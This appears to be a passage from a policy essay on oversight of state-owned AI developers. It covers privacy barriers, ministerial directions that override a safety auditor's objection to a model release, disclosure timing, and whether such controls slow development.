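His fear of surveillance is reasonable too, but it is not mainly about ownership, since he objects just as strongly to a Canadian bill that would make it easier for police to get information from private companies. A private developer under such a law could be a worse risk to privacy than a public one whose data police could get only with a warrant. The particular danger of state ownership is that police might not need to make a formal request, because the government would already own the data. A state developer would need a legal barrier between its records and other agencies, and it should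 publish how often those agencies asked for access and got it.

Smaller models also allow a technical safeguard. Anybody can download Apertus and run it on their own computer, so the Swiss state never sees the conversation. This is much harder to offer for a frontier model, which needs expensive hardware and may be too dangerous to publish. Sanders and Schneier say that Apertus performs about as well as leading commercial models did a year or two earlier, and think this is enough for most purposes. A government that accepted this limit would get many of the benefits they describe and could manage with much lighter safeguards.

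### A release over the auditor's objection

Suppose a state-owned company has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The company's safety framework allows a release only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to make the model write a working attack succeed. The safety auditor succeeds in 30 of 1,000 attempts. The minister has promised to publish the model's weights at a summit in three weeks and wants to go ahead.

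With the safeguards in place, the auditor sends a written objection to the board, the regulator and the cleared committee. The chief executive can no longer approve the release, and the board votes to refuse it. Hastings-Woodhouse would make the board's decision final, but many governments would want the power to override it, so suppose the law lets the minister do so after ten sitting days.

The minister now has to sign a direction that names the model, acknowledges the auditor's finding and gives reasons for overriding it. The direction goes to the same bodies that day. The public learns that the auditor objected and that the minister overruled the board, but not which tricks defeated the safeguards. During the wait, the legislature can vote to cancel the direction, as New Zealand's parliament already can with directions that tell Crown entities to support a whole-of-government approach.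 The regulator can ban the release under the same rules that apply to private developers, and anyone affected can ask a court whether the direction is lawful.

Without the safeguards, the minister telephones the chief executive, who would like to keep the job.

| | With the safeguards | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The minister | The chief executive, or nobody |
| What the public sees | That the auditor objected and the minister overruled the board | A press release about the new model |
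| Who is told | The regulator, the public auditor and the cleared committee, on the same day | Whoever the minister chooses |
| Who can stop it | The legislature, the regulator or a court, before the release | An employee who leaks the test results |

If an attacker later uses the model to shut down a hospital, the first case leaves a document with the minister's name and reasons. In the second, the minister can call the release a technical decision, and the company can say it did what the government wanted.

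The timing of disclosure matters more than any one person's sign-off. In the OneWeb case, the public saw the official's objection 26 days after the minister had overruled it and 19 days after the government announced the purchase. That delay was acceptable for an investment that a committee could examine afterwards. If the government had been publishing model weights, thousands of people could have had copies by then. A developer that only offers access through its own servers can switch a model off, so a much shorter wait before release would be enough.

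The safeguards can still fail. A government with a large majority could win the vote, and the regulator might not dare to act. If the auditor missed the problem, the process would never start. But the safeguards make several people decide in time, knowing that others will be able to find out what they did.

### Whether the controls would make the developer too slow

Ministers are likely to object that waiting for committees could let a rival state get ahead. This objection has some force, but applies much more to some safeguards than to others.

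Signing and publishing a written direction takes almost no time, and it can even speed things up. The OneWeb direction came within a day. In April 2025 Britain wanted to take control of British Steel's blast furnaces before they shut down. The responsible official agreed with the plan but could not vouch for its cost or feasibility, so the minister issued a direction and officials went ahead (Markson, 2025, *British Steel*). The Institute for Government (2021), a London think tank, found that ministers gave 19 directions in 2020, during the pandemic, compared with fewer than three in an average year over the previous decade. Officials could act before they had finished the analysis because ministers had accepted responsibility for the gaps.

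Emergency reporting can also be fast. In 1959 the US government created a system called CRITIC to carry urgent warnings to the President. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour within a year, and a similar system could carry warnings about a dangerous model.

A safety audit adds time to development, but much of it can run alongside the developer's work. If training takes 100 days and an audit takes 30, an auditor who first sees the model after training adds 30 days, but one who can test earlier versions during training might add only 10. This saving depends on access to those earlier versions, which developers tend to resist.

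Requiring binding approval before a model is used inside the laboratory could slow the developer far more. If the model would speed up the developer's own research, a month's wait delays every later model as well. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the plan would slow the project down and argues that the government should prepare for this. Anyone who thinks a rival's victory would be worse than a serious accident will not be persuaded, and evidence from water utilities or post offices cannot settle that disagreement.

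Governments should at least check how close the race is. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less careful. The plan therefore has a separate body track rivals, because the teams that build the models could exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster.

If the race really is close, the law could let a minister suspend the board's veto for 60 days at a time. Each suspension would need a new signature and a report to the cleared committee. The developer could then move faster, with the minister responsible for each suspension, while the audit and incident reporting continued.
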